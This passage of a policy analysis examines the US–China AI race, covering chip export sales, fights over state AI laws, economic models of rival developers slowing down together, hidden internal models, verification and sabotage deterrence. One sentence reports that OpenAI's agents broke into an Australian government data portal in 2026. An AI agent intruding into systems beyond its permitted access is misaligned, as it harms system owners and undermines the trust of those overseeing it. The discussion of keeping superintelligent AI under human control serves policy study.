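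The Trump administration has cited the race with China in rejecting a slowdown, while approving chip sales to China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is more than a thousand times the rented capacity that triggers the November chip rule. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of its H200 chips to China.

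Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that China will have less reason to develop its own if it can buy them. Alexander doubts this, because China has repeatedly bought foreign technology and learned to make its own. But even if the supporters are right, anyone willing to give up that much computing power for a long-term benefit can hardly object to safety rules over a delay of a few days.

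### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner also argues that moving faster now would let developers be more cautious later. They may need to slow down for perhaps six months, just as AI begins to improve itself, to make sure they can control it. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. He calls slowing down in this way "cashing in" part of the lead. Trump has made a looser version of this argument, saying that winning would help to address the risks, according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

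In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is bigger, which supports part of the case for moving faster. A country that cares about safety therefore has good reason to want a bigger lead.

But the US lead is three to seven months, not two years, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. Moving faster would help only if China did not speed up in response and could not copy the results. Chip controls and better security are more promising ways to widen the gap, because they hold China back without making American developers less careful.

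No single American company can use the country's lead over China to slow down for safety, because its closest American rivals would overtake it long before Chinese ones did. American companies could use the lead this way only if they all slowed down at once, and a federal rule is one of the few ways to make them do so. Anyone who wants the US to lead so that it can be careful later therefore has a reason to support such rules, which the argument for speed is used to oppose.

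The leading country must also choose caution when it is needed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would do what people want. Trump gave the size of the American lead as his reason for refusing to slow down, whereas Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead gives a country room to do so.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might attack before the US could win, especially if it could see that American AI was improving rapidly, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the US. They prefer cooperation on safety, but Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would collapse because each side would be tempted to break it and win. He would offer China a deal once it knows it has lost.

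### Does talking about a race make it worse?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could do harm even if no race existed. It could discourage careful thought and cooperation, and start a real race by persuading each side that the other was already racing. They treated the risks of the language, of an actual race and of someone winning it as separate problems.

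*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the same charge against *Situational Awareness*, arguing that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national survival. Rendall and colleagues worry that China might start racing because it believes the US is racing.

It is hard to test how much the language itself contributes. Chinese officials can see American chip controls and spending on data centres, and they would probably respond to those whatever American politicians said. China also announced its 2030 goal before most of the current rhetoric. A country gains little by denying that it faces a determined rival, but the warning from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is most useful where the evidence about a rival's aims is thin, because an exaggerated claim can then lead to policies that are hard to reverse.

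Critics also question whether technology companies talk about a race with China to serve their own interests. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats to win favourable policies. In 2025 OpenAI and Google cited competition with China in their advice to the US government. But by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were supporting a slowdown, which counts against the view that they talk about China only to avoid rules.

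David Sacks, who helped shape Trump's AI policy, instead attributed the new position to self-interest. He said the companies wanted rules that would burden younger rivals and feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He also told them to slow down on their own if they were worried, since they did not need anyone's permission. A company that slowed down alone, however, would be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not.

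Abiri accepts that AI affects national security and argues that deregulation would still be a mistake. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. A biological weapon made with help from an American model could kill Americans whether or not the US was ahead of China. Dangerous abilities also spread, so a country that hurries to create them may soon face others who have them.

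The phrase "mutually assured deregulation" describes what happens if each country drops its safeguards because the other might. The description fits the US better than China, which has kept its rules for chatbots and is drafting new ones for AI agents.

Defenders of speed can answer that China's rules do little about the gravest dangers, and that American restraint would not change this. That is a good reason to doubt that unilateral American rules would make Chinese models safer, but a weak argument for leaving American models unchecked, since they are the most capable and their failures can do harm on their own.

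### The fight over state AI laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. They enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Many companies and Republicans want federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose the AI race to China, Abiri writes, and Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators often abandon a measure that is about to fail, so the vote may exaggerate the opposition. Still,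 the ban failed in a Senate with a Republican majority despite the warnings about China.

Trump then tried to get round Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which presents AI as a race with adversaries that American companies can win only if they are free from cumbersome regulation. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A year after the order, the administration still had no statute overriding state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains.

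The pressure on states had mixed results. In Utah, the Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The quoted part of the letter does not mention China, so the argument about the race may have had little to do with the bill's defeat. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

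Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a milder one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court ruled. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that month despite CCIA's request for a veto.

In Congress, supporters of pre-emption have gradually asked for less. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years instead of ten. The same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding new duties covering openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

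After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act override only state laws weaker than its own requirements. Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve much of the states' authority. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes the association's recommendations as bipartisan.

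The industry's case no longer depends much on China. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. CCIA claims that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. More than 90 per cent of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster use of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and does not measure how much state laws slow frontier developers.

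Fear of China has had more effect on the debate over chips. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

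## When would rivals slow down together?

Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, which means limiting the growth of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. A company that does this alone falls behind, so each company needs a reason to believe that its rivals will slow down too, and that they will keep to the slower pace even when they could gain by cheating.

In recent economic models, self-interest can sometimes lead rivals to slow down together, mainly when the danger is high and competitors can see what the others are building. By late November 2026, the heads of several American companies had backed pacing AI development in principle, but the US and China had agreed only to discuss AI risks, set up a channel for reporting incidents and keep people involved in military decisions.

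### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can switch at any time to any speed between a complete pause and full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g. If g is 0.5, the capability that people can handle safely rises half as fast as the capability of a firm at full speed.

There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below this safety threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk may grow as the leader moves further past the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold rises to the leader's level.

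A firm's profit grows at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they both advance at full speed.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both keep to the threshold, their profits grow at only g × (α − β), but they avoid the risk of disaster. They do better by pacing if the risk they avoid is at least as large as the growth they give up:

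hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes. With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.10 a year, the hazard must be at least 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year, for the firms to slow down together. At that hazard, if the firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year, racing and pacing are both worth ten times a firm's current annual profit. At a hazard of 0.10, racing is worth only 6.7 times that profit, while pacing is still worth ten times.

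Two cutoffs determine which behaviour is stable, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour. The same formula gives the lower cutoff, and the upper cutoff is (1 − g) × α. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15.

Below 0.05, only racing is stable, because a firm could always gain by breaking away from a shared slow pace. Between 0.05 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a firm with a small lead would earn only 1.5 per cent less by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, but that loss is enough to make it race too.

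Above 0.15, pacing is stable but racing is not, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. β does not appear in the upper cutoff because a rival that never slows down lowers the firm's profit whatever the firm does.

In practice the risk would probably change as the firms got further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore state the cutoffs in terms of an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing as unattractive as the changing risk does. Dangers far in the future count for less, so impatient firms are more likely to race.

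Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.15 to 0.06. Racing also becomes a little less dangerous, but this effect is weaker than that of the firms giving up much less growth by keeping to the threshold.

Fiercer rivalry can also help firms slow down together. Firms that mostly take customers from each other lose little by slowing down together, so the lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.01 when β rises from 0.20 to 0.28. The upper cutoff doesn't change, so the firms could still end up racing.

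### How large a lead would the leader give up?

In the model, pacing requires the leader to hold back until its rival draws level, while the rival keeps going at full speed. A leader that is too far ahead would rather keep its lead and accept the risk. Two firms that are level may also refuse to pause if safety research would take too long to catch up.

The table gives the limits for the example above, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. The calculation assumes that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is beyond the threshold. Each lead is measured as the time needed to make that much progress at full speed.

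| Hazard per year | Longest pause that level firms would accept | Largest lead that a firm at the threshold would give up | Longest time new models could stay hidden before pacing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 11 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.10 | 3.2 years | 2.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 | 4.6 years | Any | Any |

Chinese developers are roughly three to seven months behind American ones. In the example, a leader six months ahead would refuse to wait at a hazard of 0.055 but would be just willing to at 0.06. These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values, but they do suggest that a small change in perceived danger could decide whether a leader waits.

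In the 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, because the leader only has to win once and can use any spare lead to take precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a bigger lead can make the leader less careful, because the leader earns more every year that it stays ahead and so loses more by giving up a larger lead.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China, but the firms in their model care only about profit. A government that also counted the harm to its citizens would accept pacing at a lower risk, while one that thought winning would bring permanent dominance might not slow down until the risk was much higher.

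The model also has only two competitors and steady growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. When sales are rising that fast, a company that slows down gives up far more than in the example, so the danger would have to be much greater to make pacing worthwhile.

Expert opinion suggests that profit alone might not be a strong enough motive for rivals to slow down together. The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe from competition. Spread over five years, that is a hazard of about 0.036 a year, below even the lower cutoff in the example. The figure also covers events that AI companies would survive, so the risk to their profits is lower still.

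### Hidden models

In the basic model, each firm sees its rival's progress at once. Real developers use AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it.

A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. With g at 0.5, six months of undetected racing gives the firm a lead worth three months of progress. The rival then races too, which exposes both to the danger, but it can't close the gap. The threat of a race deters cheating less if the cheater would start the race ahead.

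Secrecy undermines pacing most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. In the example, at a hazard of 0.055, pacing fails if models stay hidden for more than six months. At a hazard of 0.10, it can still work if they stay hidden for almost six years.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company. This would not help below the lower cutoff, where firms prefer racing even when they can see everything.

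### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first published in December 2025, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In the paper, competitors decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy wins nearly the whole prize if its system is safe, but everyone suffers the same catastrophe if it isn't.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why rivals rush. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two countries 200. Otherwise it is worth 100 to the country that deploys first and nothing to the other. Deploying first has an expected value of −80 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200), while letting the rival go first has an expected value of −120. Each country would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed, which has a value of zero.

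If each country lost 1,000 in the catastrophe, the values would be −560 and −600. Deploying first would still be better by 40, because the loss from the catastrophe is the same in both cases. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because deployment has a negative expected value in more cases but the incentive to go first remains.

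Disaster also hurts both competitors in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so shared harm alone cannot explain why the results differ. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will press on, so a country that waits gives up the prize without becoming any safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader reduces the danger by slowing down, its rival may slow down too, and the firm in second place still earns money. In the two-country example, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −120 if it persuaded the other country to wait too.

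Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which competitors choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from an AGI that nobody can control exceeds the benefit of being first.

Today's AI industry is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, since several developers earn money at the same time and release one model after another. Tan's model would fit better if the first AGI gave its owner lasting control over everyone else. A country might therefore be willing to slow down now, but refuse once it thought a decisive lead was within reach.

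Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of destroying humanity, will not stop the race, because the prize for winning will remain. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are slight evidence against this prediction, since both companies slowed down after much smaller incidents. But they lost only weeks, and neither had a decisive prize in sight.

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage to both sides, which would be 400 in the first example. The other is to make the winner share the prize. If the countries split it equally, going first would bring no advantage. A government could impose either rule on its own companies, but no court could force the US or China to pay.

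### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. Employees cannot commit their employers to anything, but they are well placed to notice if a company secretly breaks a promise to slow down.

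Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, it set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the supporters.

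Meta was less enthusiastic. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Other critics fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies that already lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite two of them, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, whose firm backs technology start-ups.

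Letting evaluators in is a sensible first step, because companies cannot respond to rivals' progress if they cannot see it. It is also the least demanding of Amodei's steps, since a company can do it without slowing down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to keep to a particular speed. Their public statements of support could still matter if the danger lies between the model's two cutoffs, where firms may slow down if they expect others to.

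Global cooperation would have to include China, because Chinese developers could close the gap if only American companies slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower catching up is a normal part of pacing, but Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to stay ahead.

If export controls slow Chinese developers, American companies could slow down too without losing their lead. But China may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is deliberately holding it back.

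### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first exchange on AI in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The two governments prepared the next session through their existing trade talks.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, their governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

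On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them could help even if neither country slows down, because Chinese developers publish few tests for the most serious dangers.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. The US had tightened its chip controls three days earlier, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures.

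The most specific result was an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's official news agency gave a broader account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

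Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military promise will work. The promise would be hard to check, since an outsider watching a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it. It limits how the two countries use AI but does not slow AI development. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with their competition.

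United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the dialogue. No report cited here confirms that the session took place or describes a result.

The incident channel also lacks important details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, one investor asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to alert each other (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

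Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal in 2026. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation from Washington would help if Beijing believed it.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations allow, VOA reported. He thinks China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up.

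### What would an agreement have to verify?

A pacing agreement would first need a shared definition of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real developers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards work. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account belonging to Chinese state television, expected the November session to start with this problem. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed common categories and grades of risk as the first possible topic, followed by rules for reporting incidents and broader international participation.

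Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, suggested in a 2026 Caixin column (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) that US-China talks address a narrower subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Governments could check this more easily than a company's speed, because developers can show inspectors their test results. But a rule about releases would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest are the hardest to control.

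To enforce a limit on speed, inspectors would also need to know how much computing power each side was using and for what. Large data centres are hard to hide, but from outside they look the same whether they are training a new model or serving customers. Counting chips becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

Inspectors inside the companies could see much more, including capabilities that come from better methods instead of more chips. But they could also learn valuable secrets, so neither government is likely to welcome the other's experts into its leading laboratories. Each could use its own inspectors and share a summary of their findings, but the other side would have to trust the summary.

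Fudenberg and Koh's model partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that the temptation to cheat would destroy an early treaty. In the model, imperfect verification is enough if it detects cheating before the gain from it outweighs the harm from the race that follows.

That answer is weaker if AI takes over AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, a month of secret work could produce as much as ten months do now, so inspectors would have far less time to notice it. Tan likewise finds that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when one side could break away.

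False alarms are another danger. In one of the strategies that Fudenberg and Koh use to sustain pacing, both firms race forever after any departure from the agreed pace. Under a real agreement with this rule, a single mistaken accusation would start a permanent race. The two countries would need a way to investigate suspicions before they retaliated, and the incident channel could be a modest start.

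### Could the threat of sabotage work?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a harsher approach, in which countries deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. They would use cyberattacks or, if necessary, destroy the project's data centres. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other can retaliate. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040* also outlines how such a threat could support cooperation between the US and China.

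In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the worst punishment for cheating is a race, and below the lower cutoff a firm doesn't mind racing. Sabotage could take away everything the cheater hoped to gain, so it might deter cheating even when neither side much feared an accident.

The main weakness of the proposal is that it is hard to tell when a rival has started racing to build superintelligence. Unlike a missile launch, such a project may look like ordinary commercial research until shortly before it succeeds. A country that attacked early might start a war over a data centre that was serving customers. If it waited for proof, the rival might already have copied the finished model to other sites.

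A country that feared sabotage could also spread its computers over many places or put them underground, which would make its intentions even harder to judge. The threat of sabotage has to be believable, and Chinese leaders might doubt that an American president would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. A cyberattack might delay the project by only a few weeks.

Sabotage therefore doesn't remove the need for verification. Both countries would still have to agree on what counts as a dash and be able to detect one early. If they could do that, they would already have much of what a pacing agreement requires.
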